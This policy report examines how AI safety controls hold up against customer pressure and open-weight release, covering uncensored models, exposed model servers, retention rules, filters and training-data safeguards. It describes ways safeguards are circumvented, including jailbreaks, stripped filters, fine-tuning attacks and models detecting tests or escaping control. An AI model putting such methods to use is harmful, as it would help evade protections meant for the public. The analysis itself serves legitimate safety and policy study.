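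Criminals use altered models too, but the evidence is thin. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build their own substitutes for paid criminal chatbots. WYSU mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack on Trump Tower. It also mentions legitimate uses, such as police simulations of terrorist attacks. These cases show that people with dangerous aims look for altered models, but not how many such people there are or how much the models helped.

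Most altered models are also small. In Garcia and colleagues' data, 41% had between three and eight billion parameters. Models of that size can run on a laptop but are far less capable than the best open-weight models. A criminal can partly make up for this by using two models. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which researchers used an uncensored model to write basic ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. They then improved it with a stronger model that still had its safeguards.

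### Image generators

Image generators need much less memory than the leading language models, so more of their users can run them at home. Sokhansanj left them out of the count for this reason, noting that running models locally and removing their safeguards are much more common with image models than with text models. According to Longpre and colleagues, image generators went from under 1% of Hugging Face downloads to 20% within a year of the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator.

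Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced images it judged to be sexual with a black rectangle. The filter was a separate component that ran after the model made the image, so anyone with their own copy could leave it out. Some popular programs for running Stable Diffusion at home left it out, so their users never had a filter to turn off. Nobody knows how many people kept the filter, because a home copy sends no record to the developer.

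Users later went beyond removing the filter and trained new versions of image models to depict particular people. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable versions that could each reproduce an identifiable person's likeness. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the versions targeted women. Many were for sexual images. A filter that stayed on would have blocked many of the resulting pictures. But the filter protected the women in the pictures rather than the people running the software, who had every reason to remove it.

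Image generators may show where language models are heading as home computers improve, though the comparison has limits. An imperfect sexual image of a real person still harms the victim, but malware that almost works usually does nothing, so criminals who want malware have a stronger reason to stay with a better, monitored model.

### Model servers open to the internet

People who run models at home can also create risks by accident. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but a user can open it to other machines by changing one setting. Someone may do this to use their model from a phone without realising that strangers can now use it too.

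*Silent Brothers* describes the largest detailed scan, in which SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. They saw 36% of the servers only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Nearly half of all the servers offered models that could operate other software, such as programs that run code or fetch files.

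Other scans give very different totals. According to TechInformed, Cisco found just over 1,100 open Ollama servers in 2025, while Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimated about 300,000 in May 2026. The scans used different methods, so the totals are not evidence of a 270-fold increase. Cyera's figure also counts every server reachable from the internet, including those whose owners had already installed the February fix.

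An open server, like a stolen API key, gives a stranger free computing power and makes their activity look like the owner's. A spammer can use it to write thousands of messages without opening an account. A careless owner can therefore help a criminal without ever asking the model for anything harmful.

Few of these servers were visibly set up to avoid refusals. At least 201, about 0.1% of the total, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers could see such instructions for only about a quarter of the models, but even four times as many servers would be under 0.5%. However, 7.5% of the visible instructions could have enabled harmful activity, according to a Reuters report on the same scan (Carrier Management, 2026). Some owners evidently give harmful tasks to models they haven't altered.

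### Do most users keep the original settings?

Most people who run open-weight models probably keep the developer's refusals. Altered models account for roughly 2% of downloads, and the exposed servers mostly ran mainstream families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Download and server counts don't measure people directly, and users who downloaded an altered model may use it more than others use an ordinary one, or may have tried it once and deleted it.

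Keeping a model's default safety features gives some protection. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. The altered models complied with 80% of the requests on average, and the ordinary ones with 19%. Lin and colleagues got similar results, 69% and 23%, with different models and questions. Someone who asks an ordinary model for something dangerous in a moment of anger or curiosity will therefore usually be refused, but about one request in five succeeds without any special effort.

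The defaults do far less to stop someone who has decided to cause harm. As with people who leave a monitored service, who chooses an altered model matters more than how many do, so the small share of altered downloads is weak evidence of how much serious misuse the refusals prevent. Developers are working on safeguards that survive alteration, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the techniques as immature.

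The evidence about determined users is stronger than the evidence about careless ones. The Waterloo tests and the downloadable altered models show that determined users can get around refusals. The claim that defaults prevent harm by careless users is an inference from laboratory tests, because nobody can observe what ordinary users ask a model on their own computers. Sokhansanj points out in *Local AI Governance* that research on the risks of local models still relies on extrapolating from AI in general.

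Defaults can also weaken safety when a program's developer has chosen an altered model. Garcia and colleagues found that one family of altered models powered 30% of the applications in their study, mainly because developers could install it from Ollama's library with a single command. Anyone who installs one of those applications gets a model with weakened refusals, whether or not they wanted one, and most will probably keep that default too.

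## Have AI companies loosened their controls to keep customers?

People who run their own models can remove a safeguard themselves, but customers of a hosted model have to persuade the provider to do it, and large customers can threaten to take their business elsewhere. Good evidence that this pressure works would be a provider removing or narrowing a control on a known date for a documented commercial reason. The clearest case is from 2026, when Anthropic dropped a monitoring rule for many business customers less than three months after introducing it.

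### Thirty days of stored prompts

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. Some businesses had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the new rule overrode those agreements, even for customers who used Claude through another company's cloud.

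Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the retention rule by citing attacks that can be detected only across many requests. These include espionage campaigns and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords one prompt hundreds of times to find a version that gets past the safeguards. Staff could read stored conversations only in limited circumstances, such as after an automatic flag, and each access was logged. Anthropic could reportedly keep flagged material for up to two years (Windows Report, *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*).

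Customers objected immediately. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), citing The Verge, reported the day after the launch that Microsoft was restricting its own staff's use of the model because of the rule. The rule also caused legal difficulties for banks, healthcare providers and law firms. Many must limit who sees privileged documents or unpublished financial information, and a company that lets a new supplier store such data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts.

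Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a mid-August risk report in which Anthropic called its data-logging rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. The company also expected the rule to be unpopular and to endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 19 August that it would keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models. The next day an Anthropic employee, Sholto Douglas, appeared to confirm reports that Anthropic would let customers hold the data themselves, according to The Stack. In early September Anthropic announced this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention until the system was ready.

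*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from business customers. Anthropic's own *Made with Fable 5.1* largely agrees, presenting the change as a response to customer feedback. OpenAI's announcement probably affected the timing more than the decision, because Anthropic had developed its system with more than 100 customers, which would have taken more than a day.

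The reversal put eligible customers roughly back where they had been in May. Their requests had never been searched for patterns before June, so customer pressure delayed and reshaped a new control rather than removing an old one. But Fable is much more capable than the models they used in May, so the same gap in monitoring could now allow more harm.

### What monitoring remains

Anthropic still applies its live classifiers and usage policy to customers with zero retention, and can still close their accounts. Because it keeps the classifiers' results, it could notice an account that triggers hundreds of blocks, as a crude best-of-N attack would. It is much less likely to notice a campaign in which no single request triggers a classifier. Anthropic introduced the retention rule to catch such campaigns, but five months later, in November 2026, it was still offering eligible businesses the temporary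 exemption.

The exemption covers customers' own internal applications, and only some products built on Claude may extend it to their users. A large bank is also unlikely to plan a cyberattack. The greater danger is probably that someone steals the bank's login credentials, since Anthropic admits this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

Under the new system, the customer stores the data and Anthropic's software searches it. Warnings go to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do. This should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, but it would work badly if the customer itself were misusing the AI, as a front company might, because the warnings would go to the misuser. The system's safety therefore depends on how carefully Anthropic checks who is eligible.

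OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also sends the company a short signal giving the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against an account, but its staff can't read the prompts that triggered it. The customer may share those prompts to appeal or to help an investigation. If OpenAI withdraws zero retention from a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may store the conversations its classifiers flag and let staff read them.

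Customers won the right to hold the data and, in most cases, to be the only people who read it, but neither company has offered businesses a service without monitoring.

### Filters that block less

Anthropic also narrowed two of its filters in the summer of 2026. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic feared the model could help someone make a biological weapon and did not yet have a precise filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after an update on 7 August, the system passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Fable could now interpret a patient's lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

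Anthropic also adjusted the hacking filter for Fable 5.1, and users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions. Part of the reduction came from better recognition of harmless requests, and part came from Anthropic allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in software, though not to write code that exploits them. Customers could now openly request much of the work that Anthropic had trained a filter to block after the June shutdown.

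Here Anthropic narrowed a control on a known date and for a documented commercial reason, since it lists its safeguards among the things customers had complained about. The change may still have been sensible. Anthropic had argued since June that many weaker models could find the flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable. If so, the block inconvenienced defenders without stopping attackers. The published percentages count interruptions, so they can't show whether the filters became less safe. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests each version let through.

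In another case, Anthropic kept a control but made it visible after users complained. It had initially limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling them. Anthropic told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A visible block is fairer to honest users, who no longer mistake a restriction for a bad answer, but people trying to get round the limits can also see when an attempt has failed.

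### Erotica and open weights

OpenAI's record on loosening adult-content rules to attract customers is mixed. The company relaxed ChatGPT's restrictions on sexual and violent material in February 2025, allowing more of it in suitable contexts, according to the OECD's *OpenAI loosens ChatGPT content rules with adult mode, reduces censorship* (2025). The OECD's entry does not mention a commercial reason, though looser rules seem an obvious way to attract customers.

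In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to go further and allow erotica for verified adults, saying the company should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Staff, investors and advisers had opposed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) reports that one adviser warned the product could become a "sexy suicide coach".

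Competition seems to have discouraged the looser rule here. Tech Newsday links the decision to OpenAI's wish to concentrate on its main products as Anthropic and Google became stronger rivals. Another competitor, xAI, did have laxer rules and offered a "Spicy" mode in its chatbot Grok, but people had also used Grok to make fake nude pictures of real people, including children. Investors may have seen erotica as a greater risk to OpenAI's income than losing the customers who wanted it.

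Closed-model companies have also released some open weights. OpenAI gave up control of gpt-oss-120b when it published the model, as described earlier. AiNews' *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* covers a more specialised release that finds and masks names, account numbers and other personal details in text. A business can run it on its own machines before sending documents to a hosted model. OpenAI released it in response to customers' worries about privacy, but gave up little control by doing so, because a program that masks names is of little use to a hacker. The weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models remain private.

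### Controls that became stricter

Over the same period, providers tightened other controls, often because of governments or courts. Before Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic promised US officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, and added the filter mentioned above, which customers had not asked for and which made the product worse for programmers. It also assigned a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

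Because of European law, Anthropic now also puts an invisible watermark in text from models released after 2 August 2026, so that regulators, journalists and others with access to a detector can estimate whether Claude helped write it. The watermark contains no information about the user, so it may help to expose an influence campaign's articles but not the account that produced them.

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, and in September the company introduced parental controls and announced software to estimate users' ages. Age checks can also allow looser rules, as Altman's plan for verified adults showed. Anthropic uses identity checks in a similar way. Security specialists and biologists who give up their anonymity and pass its vetting can get Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions on their work. Anthropic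 can then keep the restrictions for everyone else.

Some tighter controls protect the provider's own business. Companies have used thousands of fake accounts to distill Claude, which means training another model on its answers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new developer accounts from using a well-known technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Anthropic describes distillation as a safety risk because the copy may have no safeguards, but a cheap copy would also take its customers. OpenAI can now keep business customers' data for longer than 30 days to prevent harm, and not only when the law requires it, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

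| Date | Change | Effect | Main documented reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | ChatGPT allows more sexual and violent material | Looser | None found |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | Stricter | Followed a lawsuit |
| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves erotica | Planned loosening dropped | Staff, advisers and investors |
| June 2026 | Anthropic stores all prompts to its best models | Stricter | Its own safety policy |
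| July 2026 | Fable 5 returns with another hacking filter | Stricter | US government |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 answers more biology questions | Looser | Users' complaints and a better filter |
| August 2026 | Anthropic must watermark text from new models | Stricter | EU law |
| September 2026 | Anthropic restores zero retention for some businesses | Looser | Business customers |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities | Looser | Customers' complaints and a better filter |

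Customers account for most of the loosening in 2026, and governments for much of the tightening. But the public record could be missing the most important weakening of controls, because companies usually advertise the rules they relax to please customers but not the cuts they make to their monitoring budgets.

Anthropic also lost the Pentagon's business rather than drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Five months later, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* found that businesses were still paying premium prices for Claude despite complaints about its cost and restrictions. A provider whose models are among the best can evidently keep some unpopular rules, though one with weaker models might have to loosen them sooner.

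### The letter in defence of open weights

The argument over customer control became public in July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. US officials were considering action against Chinese developers, including sanctions on those they accused of distilling American models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. The letter urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely.

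Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first, but did so over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August and reported that Microsoft had organised the letter. Anthropic never signed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July.

The signatories argued that open weights give customers control. A company that runs its own copy can keep its data, adapt the model to its needs and move it to different machines without depending on one provider. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since these models can be breached or misused, or can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. They believed open models let many researchers look for flaws and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. But they conceded that developers lose control of weights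 once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse.

A break-in at Hugging Face that July supports the point about defenders. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that closed American tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so the open-weight model GLM 5.2 analysed it instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions. Filters can put investigators at a disadvantage when they can't distinguish them from attackers.

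Amodei agreed with much of the letter. On Anthropic's website, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and accepted that they give customers more control. He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, because he thought legitimate American businesses were unlikely to be the ones using them for crime. But he argued that open-weight models can be riskier than closed ones, because safeguards are hard to add, use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the models. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release.

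He also doubted that wide access always favours defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defenders with the same model would still be too late, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

### Which side has the better argument?

The phrase "single points of failure" covers two different dangers. One is that customers suddenly lose a model they need, and more copies make them safer from that, as the withdrawal in June showed. The other is that the model helps people build weapons, in which case keeping it with one provider lets somebody stop it. The signatories are right that thieves could steal a closed model's weights. But a stolen model is about as hard to control as a published one, so the risk of theft is a reason to improve security rather than to publish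 the weights.

The letter's main weakness is timing. Its signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That can work for a hosted model, which the provider can withdraw after the first serious incident, but by then the developer of an open-weight model can no longer withdraw it. Amodei's case for testing first is therefore stronger for capabilities that could kill many people. For most business tasks, the worst plausible harm is small, and the letter's case for cheap models that customers control is more persuasive. Hacking is harder to judge because it depends on whether defenders fix flaws faster than attackers find them, and neither side offered data on that.

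Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and the letter asked policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power. Microsoft rents out servers, and Meta has published models of its own. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and K3 was a cheaper competitor. The White House said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable. The investor Bill Gurley said that open weights competed with Anthropic's business strategy. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to "kneecap open source".

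The most credible claims are those that went against the speaker's interest. Amodei opposed a ban he admitted would protect American AI companies from competition, and the signatories admitted that nobody controls weights after release. The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency because in June the company had objected to the government restricting Fable when other models could do the same things. But Anthropic was asking to keep selling a model it could monitor and switch off, which is different from publishing a model it could no longer monitor or switch off.

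Google and OpenAI appear to have signed the letter against their interest too, since Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes them as Anthropic's main closed-model rivals. But the letter did not commit them to publish any model or relax any control. Their signatures show that supporting open weights had become the popular position in the industry, not that either company had loosened its controls.

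### Do businesses want no off switch, or their own?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has made the most detailed public case for customers' control. In July 2026 he warned that businesses using models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's were "paying twice", once in money and again by giving the developers access to their know-how (Nolan, 2026). In October he argued that companies should treat every advanced model as an insider risk, like an employee with access to important systems who might make a mistake or be controlled by an attacker.

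Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, quotes Nadella as writing that an authorised person "should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". He also thought the company using the model should decide what the model can access, keep tamper-proof records of its actions and never depend on one model alone for an important result. He summed this up as a need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

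Such a brake works on both hosted and open-weight models because it is outside the model. Suppose a bank's AI agent starts sending payments to the wrong accounts. A bank employee can stop the payments immediately by cancelling the agent's permission to use the payment system. The provider might not notice the problem for hours, and could stop the agent only by cutting off its access to the model.

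The businesses that helped to design Anthropic's new safeguards similarly asked to hold the logs and encryption keys and to have their own staff review warnings. One bank welcomed an arrangement in which "we keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection". None of the customers Anthropic quotes asked it to give up the power to close accounts or withdraw a model. But Anthropic chose whom to quote, and companies that object to that power may already have moved to open-weight models.

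Nadella also has a commercial interest. ITPro points out that Microsoft sells many AI products itself, and a company that wants its own controls around other developers' models may well buy those controls from Microsoft. His advice is still sound for a business whose agents can spend money or delete files.

A customer's ability to stop a model can't replace the provider's, because it protects the customer from the model but doesn't protect other people from a customer who misuses it. In a gang that uses AI for fraud, the person authorised to stop the model is one of the fraudsters. A company can stop its own copy of a model, but if the model turns out to be dangerous, thousands of other owners would each have to decide to stop theirs.

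The two switches can coexist, so businesses that want their own don't necessarily weaken the provider's. The two conflict only if customers also insist that the provider never use its switch. Nadella's rule against depending on a single model offers a way to avoid that conflict, since a company with a tested backup can tolerate a provider being able to switch its model off.

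## Which controls can last when users are free to leave?

A company with a tested backup can accept that its provider is able to cut off its access, but the provider has no such power over someone who runs a private copy of a model. A safety measure can still affect this person if the developer took it before publishing the weights, or if it applies to something the copy depends on, such as a download site or a chip.

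The table compares the main proposals by what they prevent, whether they work on a self-hosted copy, what evidence supports them and whether buyers have a reason to accept them. Acceptance matters because a buyer who dislikes one model's restrictions can often download a different model.

| Proposal | What it mainly prevents | Does it work on a self-hosted copy? | Evidence | Do buyers have a reason to accept it? |
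|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Publication of very dangerous models | Yes, if the test comes before publication | Developers already do it, but tests are becoming less reliable | Yes, it costs them only a wait |
| Publishing weights later | Attacks before defenders are ready | Only until publication | Little | Mostly, because older models remain available |
| Leaving out or removing dangerous knowledge | Use of the model as a substitute for expertise | Yes, but users can put knowledge back | Experiments on small and medium-sized models | Yes, unless they need that knowledge |
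| Rules set by hosts, download sites, app stores and payment companies | Easy access | No, though copies become harder to find | A few cases | Seldom, but they may have no choice |
| Encrypted weights | Copying and tampering | Yes, until someone extracts the weights | Early commercial use | Yes, if they want privacy rather than independence |
| Chips that report their location or accept a shutdown order | Smuggling | Hardly, because the chip doesn't judge how people use a model | Location software exists | Few do |

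### Testing a model before anyone can copy it

A developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can still keep the weights private. Testers of an open-weight model have to assume that some users will remove its safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way by fine-tuning a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It published the original after finding that even this copy fell below its "High" danger threshold. A hosted model with the same abilities could pass more easily, because its provider can count filters, monitoring and bans as part of the defence.

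OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading closed-model companies, both want the law to require tests. OpenAI asked for evaluations that a model must pass before release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), Anthropic's draft law would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. This power would apply only to risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

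Tests can miss dangers, however. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing has become harder, because models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Missing a danger is more serious with open weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model after release.

Three bills in Congress would make testing compulsory or give the government more power over its results. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two rely on independent organisations. MONITOR would require the government's approval before release, and FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. Most of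 the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, long enough for developers to publish several more generations of open models.

Blocking a release would work equally well on open and hosted models, but stopping a model after release would work less well on open ones. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise emergency authority to stop dangerous models in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A separate bill would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could switch off a hosted model such as Claude, but the government could at most stop American companies from hosting or distributing an open model, and existing copies would keep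 running.

### Publishing the weights later

A developer can also offer a model on its own servers first and publish the weights months later. In the meantime, it can watch for misuse, and software companies can use the model to fix flaws in their products. OpenAI tried a form of staged release with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months. It found no strong evidence of misuse, but GPT-2 was too weak for this to be good evidence about today's models.

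Özcan and colleagues propose making a model more open only as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. One obstacle they identify is that a company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If one developer waits nine months and a rival publishes an equally capable model after four, the last five months of waiting protect nobody. Open models are only about four months behind closed ones on average, so a long delay helps only if most developers agree to it. A delay's value, like that of the lock on a new game, also depends on what happens before it ends.

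### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Trained refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. If a subject was never in the training data, an attacker has to train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They made a list of suspicious terms and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. One filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. Another, used in the final stage of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters.

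The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects but performed as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material it had removed, over 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas attackers can usually defeat earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

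But an attack of this size takes little computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so this attack needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations (6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens). One modern data-centre chip can do that in roughly nine hours. A well-funded attacker could afford to train for much longer if they could find enough suitable text.

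The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, made this harder, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and search together. Filtering therefore works better against people who need the model to supply the expertise than against people who already have the right documents.

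Filtering training data more precisely removes more of the targeted knowledge from a model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest model trained on the filtered data was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to using about a 30th of the computing power.

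In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered their models' training data and also trained the models to be bad at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. At a billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, while one with the extra steps needed 2.09 million. The effect grew with model size: the extra steps increased the fine-tuning needed threefold at 113 million parameters and 20-fold at a billion.

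Training on twenty novels' worth of text is still a small obstacle, since one data-centre chip could complete it within minutes. That is far less text than O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because they tested different abilities, predicting the wording of medical papers and answering questions about biological weapons, in models of different sizes.

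All these models are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained. Larger models might resist better, as Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest, but they might also infer missing facts from related ones. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders find it hard to judge how common such filtering is, because AI companies seldom describe their training data.

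Most buyers would accept a model with virology filtered out, because they don't need it for work such as writing software or summarising contracts. Filtering out hacking would reduce the model's usefulness more, because the understanding of code needed to repair it can also be used to break it. Filtering is therefore more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

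A filtered model is also useless to a vaccine laboratory that needs the missing knowledge. The developer could train a second model for the laboratory, but Anthropic points out that this would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, GRAM, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

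GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. During training, the virology module always learns from text about virology, while the main part of the model learns from it only some of the time. The developer can later switch the module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else, or delete it before publishing the weights.

The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module removed, the model performed on that subject much like a model never trained on it, and it resisted fine-tuning about as well. One training run replaced five, at a fifth of the cost. GRAM also closely matched filtering in models of up to five billion parameters.

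Developers can't label all their training data correctly, so the researchers repeated the experiment with half the labels missing. With GRAM's modules off, the model was as good at the restricted subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. With filtering, it was as good as an ordinary model after 85%, because the unlabelled documents went into the main model. GRAM did much better than filtering, but it still left the model with a great deal of restricted knowledge. The fine-tuning attack also used only about half a million tokens for each subject. Anthropic's *Modular pretraining enables access control* calls the work preliminary and says the company has not applied it to its production models.

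GRAM requires a developer to train a new model, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted existing open-weight models made of many experts, the design that Kimi K3 uses. They added new experts and trained them on the dangerous material, while the original experts trained on everything else. They then cut out the new experts and removed some of the knowledge that remained. In a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, cutting out the experts lowered the score on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than three.

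Most of the knowledge also stayed out of the model during 250 million tokens of further training. The model's score on the weapons-related test, where guessing would score about 25%, rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

The experiment shows that a developer can keep improving a model without bringing much of the dangerous knowledge back into the version it publishes. It is weaker evidence that the published version would resist attackers. During the further training, the researchers put the removable experts back so that dangerous knowledge would collect there, then cut them out again at the end. A developer can do that, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. The training also used standard material, whereas an attacker would choose text about weapons.

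### Companies between the developer and the user

People who avoid a model's developer may still depend on other companies to run the model. These third-party hosts have usage policies and can close accounts, and some filter content. When Microsoft began hosting DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, it turned on a content filter by default but let customers switch it off. Someone misusing a model can still move to another host, and there is little public evidence of how much misuse hosts catch.

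Websites that distribute models can remove them or ask users to identify themselves before downloading. Hugging Face lets developers require contact details, and in 2022 it disabled a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from the extremist forum 4chan. Removal mainly stops casual users, and it works best soon after publication, before many copies exist.

App stores have the most power on phones, especially iPhones, where most users can install software only from Apple's store. Google's store requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. In 2024, Apple removed several apps for making fake nude pictures after journalists found them. But a user with an ordinary computer can install a program like Ollama without an app store.

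Payment companies have forced the clearest change. In 2025 card processors pressed Civitai, a large website for sharing image models, to restrict its content. Civitai tightened its rules, lost card payments anyway, and then banned models that depict real people. The ban addressed a serious harm that users of those models had no reason to prevent. Payment companies can put similar pressure on paid companion services that run uncensored models, but they have no power over people who download free models.

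Such pressure can also remove legal material. Later in 2025, the game store itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including legal ones, after complaints to payment companies. A company that earns a small fee on each payment has little reason to examine every case. Customers have no say in its rules and may have nowhere to appeal.

### Weights that run only on approved hardware

A developer could give customers an encrypted copy of a model that only approved hardware can decrypt. Deep-Lock, a design from 2020, encrypts each weight with a secret key, so the model gives useless answers without it. In a newer approach, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a trusted execution environment on the customer's premises. The hardware proves which software it is running, and the developer's server then releases the key. The trusted execution environment can also run a filter, as it can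 in an encrypted chatbot.

Google already sells something similar, which lets organisations run its Gemini models on hardware in their own buildings while Nvidia's sealed processors protect the weights. A bank or government ministry gets privacy and can keep working if its internet connection fails, so it has a good reason to accept the sealed processors.

The same lock would disappoint a customer who wanted independence. If the key expires every month, the developer can end access by not renewing it. If the key never expires, the developer can't revoke access but can still prevent tampering. In either case, one successful attack on the hardware could release an unlocked copy for everyone. Auditors found flaws in WhatsApp's sealed processors, so this is a realistic danger, particularly when the attacker owns the machine. Customers could also choose an open-weight model with no lock, so they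 would probably accept encryption only if the locked model were noticeably better.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

Some American politicians want a control in the chip itself, mainly because they are concerned about smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips.

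A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within four milliseconds after the server sends its message, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. The chip also has to sign the answer with a secret key, or another chip could reply in its place.

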